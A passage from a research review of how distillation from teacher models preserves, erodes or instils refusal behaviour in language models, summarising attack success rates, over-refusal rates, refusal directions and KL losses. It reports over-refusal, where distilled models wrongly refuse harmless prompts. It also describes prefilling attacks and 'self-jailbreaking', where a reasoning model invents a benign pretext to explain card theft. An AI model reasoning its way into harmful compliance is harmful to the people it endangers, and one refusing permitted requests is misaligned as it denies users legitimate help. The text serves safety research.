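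The student can escape this trade-off by learning to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, but only if the training data includes both. Budathoki and colleagues distilled on harmless instructions alone, so the loss never included their teacher's refusals of harmful prompts. Developers who want to transfer refusals therefore add harmful prompts. *PolicyAlign* has a strong language model write requests that violate the policy. *On-Policy Distillation for LLM Safety* (2026) uses two teachers to repair a model that has lost its safety training. The original safe model provides the target for harmful prompts, and a teacher with the skills the damaged model should keep provides the target for ordinary tasks.

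### Why the first few tokens matter

All these calculations treat refusing as a single choice. This is a fair simplification for many chat models, because the first few tokens of the response largely determine whether the model refuses.

Qi and colleagues showed this by giving pre-trained models with no safety training the beginning of a reply and letting them continue it. When the reply began with "I apologize, but I cannot", the share of harmful replies fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama-2-7B and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma-7B. The models could already continue a refusal, but they rarely began one.

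The opposite intervention can undo safety training. When the researchers supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama-2-7B-Chat continued harmfully in 42.1% of cases, rising to 57.0% with 40 tokens. They also compared the next-token distributions of safety-trained models and their base models along harmful answers, and found that the KL divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than later. They call this pattern shallow safety alignment.

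If the opening of a response is so important, protecting it should preserve refusals. When Qi's group fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on a harmless task, summarising conversations, the model's attack success rate (ASR) rose from 1.5% to 23.4%. When they added a penalty that strongly discouraged changes to the first five tokens, the ASR rose only to 3.2%, and the summaries were almost as good.

This is a problem for anyone who monitors distillation by its average loss. In the first row of the table on starting points, forward KL is 5.89 nats at the opening token. If the two models agree perfectly on the rest of a 300-token refusal, the average is only 0.02 nats per token, even though the student almost never refuses.

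Fu, Yu and colleagues measured the gap between teacher and student as the average of forward and reverse KL. The student was Qwen3-0.6B, and the teacher was the same model with an instruction to refuse. Across 500 of the student's replies to harmful prompts, the gap peaked within the first 10 tokens and fell off after about 30. Some of the largest gaps were at "Here", "Sure" and "Certainly", and others were at formatting such as titles and bold type. Supervised fine-tuning on the model's own refusals left a substantial gap, including at the early tokens. The researchers attribute this to a loss that weights every position equally.

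There are at least two explanations for why safety training concentrates on the opening of a response. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) starts from the fact that a base model can already continue a refusal once it has begun. The later tokens are then easy to predict, so they produce little gradient and training mainly changes the first ones. The proof assumes that the base model is almost certain of each later token. In measurements on two Llama models, the probability of these tokens rose sharply after the opening but levelled off at around 0.5, where the formal bound is too loose to be useful. The paper treats the measurements as support for a softer version of the claim, which seems reasonable.

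*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) attributes the concentration to the structure of next-token training more generally. Early tokens affect every later prediction, so they receive gradient from many terms of the loss, while later tokens receive it mostly from their own terms. On this account, the concentration should also appear in text other than refusals.

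Safety training can reach further into a reply. Qi's group fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 harmful requests, and half the time the training reply began with up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer before refusing. The attack's success rate fell from 42.1% to 2.8% when it supplied five tokens, and from 57.0% to 4.5% when it supplied 40. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that training in stages suppressed unsafe tokens 2.7 times as strongly as standard DPO at positions 20 to 100. In *ShallowDefend* (2026), the model assesses a request before committing to an answer, and training has its largest effect around that decision rather than at the first token. Reverse and forward KL might therefore differ most at the decision, wherever it falls in the reply.

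A model may also detect harm without refusing. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the tokens that normally introduce an assistant's turn into the middle of replies and examined the model's internal state at those tokens. The further a reply had gone, the easier it was to tell from that state whether the reply was harmful. The signal was much weaker at the tokens the model had generated itself. So a student that continues a harmful answer may still have some of what it needs to refuse, even if its next-token probabilities hardly show it.

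### Predictions for retention and transmission

Retention concerns whether a student that already refuses harmful requests still does so after distillation. If the training prompts are all harmless, KL direction should matter less than the prompts and their format, because neither loss compares the models on a harmful request. Reverse KL could even weaken refusals slightly more than forward KL. Suppose the student opens 5% of its replies to a harmless prompt with a refusal and the teacher 0.1%. Reverse KL pushes these refusals down about four times as hard as forward KL, and since the student uses the same weights for every prompt, it might also start refusing fewer harmful requests.

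If the training mix includes harmful prompts that the teacher refuses, a student that also refuses them should stay safe under either loss. The losses should differ most when the teacher is less strict than the student. In the last row of the table on starting points, the student refuses 99% of the time and the teacher 30%, and forward KL pushes the student towards compliance about 13 times as hard as reverse KL does. Reverse KL should preserve these refusals for longer because it is slow to change a student that is already nearly certain. It does not do so by selecting the teacher's refusal peak, since this teacher mostly complies.

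Transmission requires the student to learn refusals it lacks. If the student almost never refuses at the start, forward KL should teach them faster, provided the training mix contains enough harmful prompts. Reverse KL should be faster at removing the remaining compliance if the student already refuses about half the time. When the student cannot tell harmful requests from similar harmless ones, a teacher that refuses the harmful ones more firmly should also make the student refuse more of the harmless ones under reverse KL.

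*Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026) reports the lowest attack success rate with reverse KL, while *EOPSA* (2026) reports the best average safety with forward KL. If the students' starting points explain this disagreement, the students that did better with forward KL should have refused less often before training.

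## What distillation does to refusals the student already had

Budathoki and colleagues tested three students, including the Gemma student that lost refusals while training on harmless instructions. All three refused most harmful requests before this training. The researchers also repeated the training with reverse KL and with a combination of the two losses, so their paper is a direct but small test of the predictions about retention.

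### Three students and one harmless dataset

The students were the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 3B. Their teachers were models from the same families with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The training set was Dolly, a collection of everyday instructions with written answers ("What percussion instruments are easy to learn?" is typical). Half of the loss was cross-entropy on those answers, and half was forward KL between teacher and student. The students trained for eight passes over 11,435 examples with LoRA, which freezes a model's weights and adjusts small matrices added to them.

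The researchers trained each student once with its model family's chat template (chat formatting) and once with plain formatting, which replaces the template's markers with the labels "Instruction" and "Response". They then ran the safety tests on all the students in chat format, since that is how people normally use these models. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) in percent.

| Student | Distillation | AdvBench | JailbreakBench | SORRY-Bench | HarmBench |
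|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | None | 3.0 | 7.3 | 26.7 | 12.2 |
| Llama | Plain | 3.1 | 6.0 | 27.4 | 29.8 |
| Llama | Chat | 5.0 | 8.8 | 30.9 | 39.8 |
| Gemma | None | 0.0 | 1.5 | 16.0 | 11.6 |
| Gemma | Plain | 0.0 | 1.5 | 19.2 | 14.3 |
| Gemma | Chat | 4.0 | 6.5 | 51.4 | 19.6 |
| Qwen | None | 0.0 | 2.8 | 36.3 | 17.7 |
| Qwen | Plain | 1.1 | 3.3 | 34.9 | 17.8 |
| Qwen | Chat | 5.9 | 11.0 | 41.0 | 30.8 |

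With chat formatting, the ASR rose in all 12 comparisons. With plain formatting, it stayed within about three points of the original, except for Llama on HarmBench.

Budathoki's group suggests that safety training teaches a model to associate refusals with the conversational markers. Training on thousands of harmless answers that follow the same markers may then weaken that association. But no single marker accounts for the effect. When the researchers removed the beginning-of-turn and end-of-turn markers from the test prompts, the chat-distilled students were still 6 to 9 points less safe on HarmBench than the original students.

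Plain formatting gives a lower average ROUGE-L score on harmless instructions, 24 to 25 compared with 29 to 30 after chat formatting. Mixing the two formats gives a slightly better trade-off between utility and safety. When half of Gemma's examples used chat formatting, the student got about 90% of the utility gain from full chat formatting, but only about 60% of the increase in ASR on SORRY-Bench.

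The protection also depends on the format of the test prompts. With plain prompts, the plain-distilled Gemma student had an ASR of 41.0% on SORRY-Bench, against 19.9% for the original student. On HarmBench its ASR was 34.8%, higher than the chat-distilled student's 27.6%. So plain training may damage refusals mostly on plain prompts, which the main tests leave out. A company that controls how prompts reach its model could accept that, but anyone who downloads the weights can choose the format.

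### Giving teacher and student different formats

In ordinary distillation, the teacher and student read the same prompt. Budathoki and colleagues also gave them different prompts to find out whose format matters. Each cell shows the ASR on SORRY-Bench, then on HarmBench.

| Student's format | Teacher's format | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Plain | 27.4 / 29.8 | 19.2 / 14.3 |
| Plain | Chat | 26.4 / 11.4 | 16.9 / 12.5 |
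| Chat | Plain | 28.3 / 13.4 | 18.3 / 12.8 |
| Chat | Chat | 30.9 / 39.8 | 51.4 / 19.6 |

The numbers better fit the paper's statement that the large loss appears only when both models use chat formatting than its conclusion that the student's format is the main cause. If the student's format were the main cause, the third row should look like the fourth, but it looks much more like the second.

Half of the distillation loss is ordinary fine-tuning, and fine-tuning alone in chat format had raised Gemma's ASR on SORRY-Bench to 53.2%. Surprisingly, adding a teacher that was given plain prompts kept the ASR at 18.3%, so the teacher seems to have protected the student's refusals despite the mismatch in prompt format.

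One possible explanation is that the teachers had already been fine-tuned. The main text describes them as ordinary instruction-tuned models, but an appendix calls them fine-tuned. The Llama teacher's utility score there is 30.4, almost the same as that of a Llama 8B fine-tuned in chat format (30.3) and far above that of the unmodified model (20.2). A teacher already fine-tuned on Dolly would move a student in the same direction as the written answers, at least when prompts were in the format used to train the teacher. With plain prompts, the teacher might behave more like the original model and limit how far the student moved in that direction.

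Such a teacher might also have lost many of its own refusals. Chat-format fine-tuning raised the 9-billion-parameter Gemma's attack success rate on SORRY-Bench from 12.1% to 46.4%. This matters less when the training prompts are all harmless than it would in a test of whether refusals pass from teacher to student.

### The refusal direction

The researchers also compared each student's refusal direction before and after distillation. To find this direction at each layer, they subtracted the average internal activations for harmless prompts from the average for harmful ones and scaled the difference to length one. They compared the directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 if the direction has not turned and 0 if it has turned by 90 degrees. They also compared the projection gap, which is the distance between harmful and harmless prompts along the direction.

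| Student | Gap before | Cosine, chat | Gap, chat | Cosine, plain | Gap, plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 20.4 | 0.75 | 18.5 | 0.97 | 20.9 |
| Gemma | 368.8 | 0.53 | 175.6 | 0.99 | 355.8 |
| Qwen | 118.5 | 0.54 | 83.2 | 0.99 | 110.7 |

With chat formatting, the direction turned by about 41 degrees in Llama and nearly 60 in the other two, but it hardly moved with plain formatting. The change matches behaviour less well across families than within each one. Llama's gap shrank by only a tenth, although its attack success rate on HarmBench more than tripled.

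Part of the shift may come from how the researchers measured it. They took their harmless prompts from Dolly, the same collection as the training data, and measured every student in chat format. A student just trained to answer Dolly instructions in that format may represent them differently, which would turn the direction even if its representations of harmful prompts had not changed.

A small experiment on 40 harmful prompts tested whether the direction affects behaviour. Removing it from the chat-distilled students raised the ASR from 25% to 62.5% for Gemma and from 20% to 55% for Qwen, so what remained of it still contributed to refusals. Llama's ASR fell from 35% to 20%, but nine of its 40 replies had become repetitive or off-topic, and the judge counted those as safe. Adding the original direction to the plain-distilled students lowered the ASR to 5% for Llama and to zero for the other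 two. Adding it to the chat-distilled students would have been more informative, because they had lost more of their refusals.

### Forward, reverse and combined KL

In an appendix, Budathoki and colleagues checked that the formatting effect also occurs with other losses. The comparison below gives their results with chat formatting, again as the ASR on SORRY-Bench followed by HarmBench. They did not report the combined loss for Qwen.

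| Student | Before | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 26.7 / 12.2 | 30.9 / 39.8 | 30.3 / 26.6 | 30.4 / 26.4 |
| Gemma | 16.0 / 11.6 | 51.4 / 19.6 | 41.3 / 16.9 | 38.1 / 13.9 |
| Qwen | 36.3 / 17.7 | 41.0 / 30.8 | 40.0 / 29.4 | – |

Students distilled with reverse KL had a lower ASR than those distilled with forward KL in all six comparisons, and their utility was the same or slightly higher. The ASR gap was 13 points for Llama on HarmBench, 10 points for Gemma on SORRY-Bench, just under 3 points in one other comparison, and below 1.5 points in the remaining three. Every student was still less safe than before distillation. Formatting could matter much more than the choice of loss. For Gemma on SORRY-Bench, switching from chat to plain formatting under forward KL lowered the ASR by 32 points.

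With plain formatting the order is mixed:

| Student | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 27.4 / 29.8 | 28.1 / 12.6 | 26.8 / 12.5 |
| Gemma | 19.2 / 14.3 | 18.9 / 13.8 | 18.9 / 13.6 |
| Qwen | 34.9 / 17.8 | 33.0 / 18.4 | – |

The only gap here of more than two points is Llama's on HarmBench, where forward KL gave 29.8%. Reverse KL, the combined loss, plain fine-tuning without a teacher and both mismatched formats all left Llama between 11% and 14% on this test. Something may have gone wrong in the run that gave 29.8%. If the chat run with forward KL had a similar problem, the largest gap in favour of reverse KL would shrink too.

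Budathoki's group draws no conclusion about which loss is safer. The results fit the prediction that formatting matters more than KL direction when all the prompts are harmless, but they don't support the prediction that reverse KL might weaken refusals slightly more than forward KL.

Reverse KL may work by changing the student less, since its gradient is weak on tokens the student rarely generates. But students trained with it became just as useful as the others, so they had not simply learned less. The results don't show that reverse KL works by concentrating on the teacher's refusal peak, because the training prompts contained nothing harmful for the teacher to refuse. If the reverse KL runs kept the cross-entropy term from the main experiment, no student was trained on reverse KL alone, because that term is a form of forward KL.

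Studies of forgetting in general only partly support the idea that reverse KL causes less of it. In *Stochastic Teacher Intervention for Agentic On-Policy Distillation* (2026), where students learned multi-step tasks with occasional help from the teacher, a student's instruction-following score rose from 60.1 to 64.3 with reverse KL and fell to 55.8 with forward KL. In *Retaining by Doing* (2025), forward KL caused less forgetting when the trained model's distribution had a single peak, and reverse KL caused less when it had several. The source of the training text may matter little. In *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026), students trained on a number puzzle forgot about equally whether the teacher or the student wrote most of the text. None of the three papers measured refusals.

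### Limits of the comparison

The safety comparison of the losses comes from one study with one dataset, small LoRA adapters and no test of over-refusal.

Some entries in the paper's tables also look wrong. For Llama and Gemma, the AdvBench and JailbreakBench results for fine-tuning without a teacher seem to be fractions in a column of percentages. Llama's 0.04 on AdvBench, for example, probably means 4%, but the table lists it as a fall of almost three points. Gemma's ASR on SORRY-Bench after plain fine-tuning is 28.71% in two tables and 17.80% in another. The higher value matches Llama's result after chat fine-tuning, so it may be a copying error. These entries affect the control without a teacher but not the comparison of losses.

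Where that control looks sound, distillation is not clearly better or worse than ordinary fine-tuning. With chat formatting, the distilled students had a higher ASR than the fine-tuned ones in three of six comparisons on SORRY-Bench and HarmBench, and a lower ASR in the other three.

### Harmless fine-tuning and lost refusals

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) had already found, in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, that models lose refusals through training on harmless data, including Dolly. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo and had GPT-4 rate the models' replies to 330 harmful instructions from 1 to 5. After a single pass over Dolly, the share of replies with the worst rating rose from 0.6% to 12.1% for Llama and from 4.5% to 23.9% for GPT-3.5. Alpaca, another set of harmless instructions, raised the share more, to 16.1% and 31.8%. The Llama experiments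 updated all of the model's weights, so the problem also occurs without LoRA.

Larger learning rates and smaller batches generally made the loss of safety worse, but more passes over the data did not always do so. Qi and colleagues suggested that the model may forget its safety training while it learns something else, or that training it to be helpful may work against refusing. When they mixed 250, 500 and 1,000 examples of refusals into Alpaca, GPT-3.5's share of worst-rated replies was 21.8%, 19.7% and 22.1%, still about four times its original 5.5%.

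Distillation on harmless data has the same problem because it also trains the student further on text without refusals. Adding refusals written by a teacher doesn't reliably fix this, according to *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026).

### Models distilled on reasoning traces

The best-known case outside the laboratory is the six small reasoning models that DeepSeek made by fine-tuning Qwen and Llama models on text from R1. DeepSeek trained R1 itself using a safety reward model, which was trained on 106,000 prompts, but *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) notes that the company documents no such training for the distilled models.

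Many evaluations compare these models with the official chat versions of Qwen and Llama, but for most of the models this is not a before-and-after comparison. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) lists five of the six as starting from models without instruction tuning, which had few trained refusals to lose. Only the 70-billion-parameter model started from a chat model, Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, so it is the only one that can be used to test whether existing refusals survive distillation.

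Two groups tested that pair and got different results. *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used four English tests, three of them about cybersecurity. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) used one Chinese test.

| Test | Llama 3.3 70B | After distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Safe replies, policy violations | 52.9% | 46.0% |
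| Safe replies, cyberattacks | 27.1% | 22.3% |
| Safe replies, misuse of a code interpreter | 70.4% | 43.2% |
| Safe conversations, phishing | 4.0% | 0.0% |
| Chinese test, risky content recognised | 87.4% | 82.6% |
| Chinese test, risky questions refused | 52.5% | 55.1% |
| Chinese test, harmful replies | 6.9% | 3.5% |

In English the model became less safe on every test. In Chinese it became worse at recognising risky content in multiple-choice questions, but it refused slightly more often and gave half as many harmful replies. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the smaller Llama model improved because the training samples changed how it handles Chinese, and the same may have happened here. In English, the distilled model was more than 20 points less safe in some policy categories, such as security risks, but 11 points safer on hateful and toxic content.

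Zhou and colleagues also checked for over-refusal with 250 harmless prompts that sound alarming. Full refusals rose from 2.4% to 4.4% after distillation, a difference of only about five prompts, but this gives no sign that the model had become more willing to answer everything. When both models gave unsafe replies to policy-violating prompts, two automatic scorers rated the distilled model's replies as more useful to someone with bad intentions. ASR doesn't measure this difference because it counts both replies as failures.

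Under one type of attack, distillation did much more damage to the 70-billion-parameter Llama. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) finds that the attack's success rate rose from 7.9% to 58.6% after distillation. It also finds that distillation on reasoning made some other models more resistant to the attack.

For the five models that started without instruction tuning, comparison with the chat version instead shows whether a developer gives up safety by choosing the distilled model. On the Chinese test, the result varied by model. The distilled versions of Qwen 14B and 32B gave harmful replies 1.3% and 0.9% of the time, while their chat counterparts gave none. The smallest distilled Qwen did so 7.1% of the time, compared with 15.8% for its chat counterpart.

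*Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026), an audit of several kinds of reasoning model, found a much larger gap on adversarial harmful prompts. The safety score (100% minus the ASR) was about 80% for chat models and 20% for distilled ones. Yet the distilled models refused 32% of harmless questions about ethics, compared with 0.5% for the chat models. After three examples of how to refuse, they also leaked personal data less often, in 5% of cases compared with 22% for the chat models.

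Kini and colleagues propose using KL divergence as a warning sign of lost safety. They sampled replies from each reasoning model and measured how far its probabilities had moved from those of the matching chat model. The largest shifts often came with the largest safety losses, but not always. On neutral prompts from the toxicity test, a distilled model and one trained with reinforcement learning had similar shifts (357 and 346). Yet toxicity averaged 2.6 points above the chat models in the distilled group and 13.7 points above them in the reinforcement-learning group. A long chain of reasoning can also produce a large KL by itself, since small differences add up over many tokens.

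### Recognising harm without refusing

A reasoning model that fulfils a harmful request often still classifies it as harmful when asked. Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, tested reasoning models trained on mathematics, code and similar subjects, including the DeepSeek family. On 313 harmful requests, these models had ASRs of 60% to 95%, compared with below 5% for their counterparts without reasoning training. When asked whether the same requests were safe, the reasoning models classified 95% to 99% as unsafe.

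In 20% to 60% of the successful attacks, the model's own reasoning led it to comply. For example, when asked how to steal credit card details from a shop, one model assumed that the user was a security professional testing the shop's defences, although nothing in the prompt suggested this. The pattern also appeared in models trained only with reinforcement learning, so it does not depend on imitating a teacher.

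One of the models, s1.1-7B, allows a before-and-after comparison because it began as the chat model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and was then trained on only about 1,000 reasoning examples. Yong and Bach found a direction in its activations that tracks compliance. On harmful requests, the original model's activations pointed strongly away from compliance, while s1.1-7B's pointed towards it. As s1.1-7B's reasoning moved towards complying with a request, its internal measure of the request's harmfulness also fell. Raising that measure during the reasoning restored refusals.

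Unsafe prompts also remain distinguishable from safe ones in the activations of the distilled DeepSeek models. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained simple classifiers to tell unsafe from safe prompts using the activations of four base models, then applied them unchanged to the distilled and chat versions. On the main test, the classifiers worked almost as well as before, or slightly better, although the direction between safe and unsafe prompts had turned by 17 to 35 degrees. In the distilled models, directions unrelated to safety had turned by similar amounts.

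This makes the turned refusal directions in the Dolly experiments harder to interpret, because a turn does not by itself show that a student has stopped distinguishing harmful prompts from harmless ones. But those directions turned further, and in Gemma the gap between harmful and harmless prompts also halved, so the Gemma student may also have lost some ability to recognise harm. Tsatsos's classifiers flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts written to sound harmful, so they partly detect alarming language.

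If a model still recognises harm, restoring its refusals may take little data. Yong and Bach added 50 examples of reasoning about safety to the training of s1.1-7B, and the model then refused more than 95% of harmful requests while keeping its reasoning performance. *SafeChain* (2025) also reports that safety-focused reasoning data made two of the small DeepSeek models safer. Qi's group added as many as 1,000 refusals to Alpaca, with much less success. The model and the data were both different, but the reasoning examples may also help by showing the model how to get from recognising harm to declining the request.

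## Teaching refusal through a teacher

Developers teach a student to refuse by training it on how the teacher responds to harmful prompts. If the teacher is a commercial model that outputs only text, the student has to learn from written refusals.

### Training on written refusals

*Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* tests this with OpenAI's o1-mini as the teacher. The researchers collected o1-mini's replies to about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages and used LoRA to fine-tune three students on them for two passes. They tested the students on MultiJail, a separate collection of 3,150 harmful prompts, also in ten languages. o1-mini's own attack success rate (ASR) on MultiJail was 3.1%. The table also shows accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

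| | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASR before distillation | 12.5% | 5.0% | 5.7% |
| ASR, all of o1-mini's replies | 13.9% | 21.6% | 8.3% |
| ASR, simple refusals only | 5.9% | 12.0% | 4.0% |
| GSM8K before distillation | 70.4% | 60.6% | 92.1% |
| GSM8K, all of o1-mini's replies | 62.6% | 53.0% | 87.5% |
| GSM8K, simple refusals only | 61.5% | 55.3% | 87.7% |

Training on all of o1-mini's replies raised the ASR for every student, with the largest rise, 16.6 points, in Gemma. When the researchers repeated the training with other random seeds, the increases for Gemma and Qwen persisted, but Llama's was too small to distinguish from chance. Updating all of Gemma's weights instead of using LoRA still gave an ASR of 19.8%, so LoRA was not the cause. Three larger students, with 12 to 14 billion parameters, also became less safe.

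Part of the increase in Qwen's ASR came from better language skills. Before distillation, it answered 87% of the Swahili prompts with text that was irrelevant or not a proper sentence. Afterwards, such replies became less common and harmful ones increased by a similar amount. Most of Qwen's overall increase came from Swahili, Javanese and Bengali, so its low initial ASR partly reflected an inability to answer.

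The training replies were also not all simple refusals. A language-model judge classed 57.2% of them as simple refusals and 33.1% as "boundary" replies, which stay harmless but engage with the subject. Some boundary replies discuss controversial history, and others join a role-play but avoid its unsafe parts. A student that imitates such replies may learn to engage with harmful prompts without learning where o1-mini stops. After training on simple refusals only, Llama and Qwen were safer than before distillation, and Gemma's increase shrank from 16.6 points to 7.

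This result shows that catastrophic forgetting, in which new training erases earlier learning, can't be the main reason for the lost refusals, though the researchers also blame it. The lower mathematics scores do suggest some forgetting, but they fell about as far with the simple refusals, while safety was much better. The researchers' other suggestion, that students magnify the teacher's own rare failures, rests mainly on an analogy with studies of bias.

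The set of simple refusals was smaller, and its size alone may have limited the damage. A student trained only on short refusals might also refuse too much. The mathematics scores show that these students still answered ordinary questions, but they do not measure how the students respond to harmless questions that sound alarming.

The researchers could not compare this with logit distillation, but they cite an anonymous conference submission in which logit distillation damaged safety about 50% more than training on text. Richer information about the teacher may therefore not be enough to preserve safety if the teacher or the training text is unsuitable.

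### How a model can teach itself to refuse

A model that fulfils a harmful request will often refuse it if the prompt first instructs it to refuse. On-policy self-distillation turns the effect of that instruction into a lasting change in the model's weights. OPSA, which Fu and colleagues published in May 2026, does this in four steps:

1. The developer makes two copies of a model. The teacher's weights stay fixed and the student's change.
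2. The student answers a harmful or harmless prompt without any safety instruction.
3. The teacher receives the same prompt with an instruction in front. For a harmful prompt, the instruction is to refuse. For a harmless one, it is to answer fully and not refuse.
4. As in other on-policy distillation, the teacher scores the student's answer token by token, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

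The loss is close to zero where the two copies agree, so training mostly affects the points where the instruction makes a difference.

Testing for transmission is easier here than in ordinary distillation. A control teacher would be the same copy without the instruction, so its probabilities would exactly match the student's at the start. The loss would be zero and the student would not change. Comparing the student before and after training is therefore nearly equivalent to comparing it with a student trained by the control teacher.

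Fu and colleagues compare OPSA mainly with ThinkSafe, an earlier method that also starts from an instructed model. In ThinkSafe, this model writes refusals, a safety classifier removes the unsafe ones, and ordinary fine-tuning trains the model on the rest.

### The teacher flip rate

If an instruction hardly changes the teacher's behaviour, the student has little to learn from it. To choose a good instruction, Fu and colleagues had a language model write 30 candidates and measured the teacher flip rate of each, which is the share of harmful prompts for which adding the instruction changes the teacher's reply from unsafe to safe. A developer can measure this rate before any training.

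They then trained each of three models with three of the instructions, using only 96 harmful prompts and varying numbers of harmless ones. For Qwen3-0.6B, a single sentence telling the model never to comply with harmful prompts had a flip rate of 11%, and students trained with it still fulfilled 73% of HarmBench requests. The strictest instruction, which also ruled out partial help, safer versions and academic discussion, had a flip rate of 77.5%, and its students fulfilled only 5.1%. The weak instruction is a useful control because the model, data and training method were the same.

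In all three models, a higher flip rate went with fewer harmful replies after training. Three instructions would fall into this order by chance in one model out of six, so seeing it in all three is fairly good evidence of a trend. The evidence is too limited to predict how safe a student will be at a given flip rate.

According to the paper, over-refusal did not increase with the flip rate, but results in its appendix contradict this. On WildBenign, a set of harmless prompts, the Qwen3-0.6B students refused 0.3% of prompts with the weak instruction and 23.5% with the strict one. For Qwen3-1.7B, the rate rose from almost zero to 19%. These figures are averages, and the rates vary widely with the number of harmless training prompts, but a strict instruction can evidently make a student too cautious.

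### OPSA's results

Fu and colleagues used the strict instruction and 40,000 prompts for the main experiment. The table gives the average ASR on three tests, over-refusal rate on two, and score on five tests of mathematics, science and programming. Each cell lists the results for the original model, ThinkSafe and OPSA, in that order.

| Model | ASR (%) | Over-refusal (%) | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
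| Qwen3-0.6B | 65.9 / 19.0 / 15.4 | 1.7 / 14.8 / 6.4 | 51.7 / 44.3 / 48.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 49.2 / 13.8 / 3.9 | 0.2 / 4.6 / 11.9 | 71.4 / 67.8 / 72.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 27.3 / 1.1 / 1.9 | 0.8 / 8.1 / 6.2 | 84.0 / 83.3 / 86.6 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 73.3 / 42.0 / 32.3 | 0.7 / 13.9 / 6.3 | 61.2 / 57.6 / 60.9 |
| R1-Distill-8B | 54.8 / 10.0 / 8.8 | 0.3 / 8.0 / 4.1 | 73.0 / 71.1 / 71.8 |

The paper's headline figures use a combined safety score, which is 100 minus the average of five error rates (three for harmful replies and two for over-refusal). On this score, OPSA beat ThinkSafe by 8.85 points for R1-Distill-1.5B, 5.49 for Qwen3-0.6B and 4 on average. The combined score doesn't show how the source of the gain differs between models. About 60% of the gain for Qwen3-0.6B comes from fewer wrong refusals. For Qwen3-1.7B, a 10-point drop in ASR outweighed a 7-point rise in over-refusal. All five OPSA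 students refused more harmless prompts than the original models.

Fu and colleagues attribute the gains to training on the student's own text, but OPSA and ThinkSafe differ in other ways. OPSA trains on the teacher's full distribution at each position, while ThinkSafe trains only on the tokens in a written reply. OPSA also instructs its teacher not to refuse harmless prompts, whereas ThinkSafe uses the model's ordinary answers to them. That instruction may account for some of the reduction in over-refusal.

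The comparison also includes training on safe answers from another model, the distilled 70-billion-parameter Llama. This made four of the five models safer, though less so than the other two methods. The exception was Qwen3-8B, which started with the lowest ASR and rose from 27.3% to 34.0%. As with o1-mini, a student that already refused many requests became less safe when trained on another model's safe answers.

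OPSA's advantage was clearest against attacks that supply the beginning of a harmful answer. These succeeded 14.3% of the time against the ThinkSafe version of R1-Distill-1.5B and 3.6% of the time against the OPSA version. None succeeded against OPSA's two larger Qwen students. These results fit the large differences between teacher and student at the first few tokens. But OPSA did worse than ThinkSafe for three of the five models against an attacker that keeps revising its request based on the model's replies.

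### Other teachers and other tokens

Several other methods from 2026 use a modified copy of the student as the teacher. In PolicyAlign, Wu and colleagues give the copy a written safety policy, and in SafeSteer, Li and colleagues alter its internal activations. *Constitutional On-Policy Safety Distillation* (COPSD; Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) fine-tunes the copy before using it as a teacher. Like OPSA, *EOPSA* gives the copy instructions, but it trains on far fewer tokens.

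| Method | Teacher | What the loss covers | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPSA | Copy instructed to refuse or to answer | Every position | Half forward, half reverse KL |
| PolicyAlign | Copy given a safety policy | Every position | Reverse KL |
| EOPSA | Copy instructed to refuse | About 2% of positions | Forward KL |
| SafeSteer | Copy with a refusal direction added | 50 vocabulary entries at every position | Part of reverse KL |
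| COPSD | Copy fine-tuned, then given safety principles | Every position | Reverse KL |

PolicyAlign, by Wu and colleagues, has the clearest evidence that self-distillation can add refusals with little loss of other skills. It lowered Qwen2.5-7B's average attack success rate (ASR) on two sets of plain harmful requests and two of adversarial ones from 31.5% to 7.0%, while the model's average score on tests of knowledge and mathematics rose slightly, from 43.8 to 44.6. Fine-tuning the same model on safe replies written by a stronger model gave a similar ASR, 8.0%, but lowered the capability score to 38.0.

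PolicyAlign also caused less over-refusal than that fine-tuning. On XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that sound alarming, the original Qwen2.5-7B scored 94.4%, the PolicyAlign student 88.8% and the fine-tuned model 81.6% (higher scores mean fewer wrong refusals). The Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-14B students show the same pattern.

*EOPSA* deals with two sources of wasted training. One is that the longer the student continues an unsafe answer, the less able the teacher is to correct it. *EOPSA* measures this with the teacher rescue rate, which is how often an answer turns out safe when the student writes the beginning and the teacher finishes it. Training starts with short answers and allows longer ones as the rescue rate improves, which roughly halves the computation needed to generate text.

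The other source is that an instruction to refuse changes the teacher's style as well as its decisions. About 8% of positions produced 80% of the total KL, but at 71% of those positions the difference was unrelated to safety. EOPSA therefore trains only where the most likely token shifts towards refusal or caution, such as from the student's "The" to the teacher's "But" or "Wait". Forward KL suits these positions, where the student rarely chooses the teacher's token. The paper reports that this method gives better safety and reasoning than training on every token.

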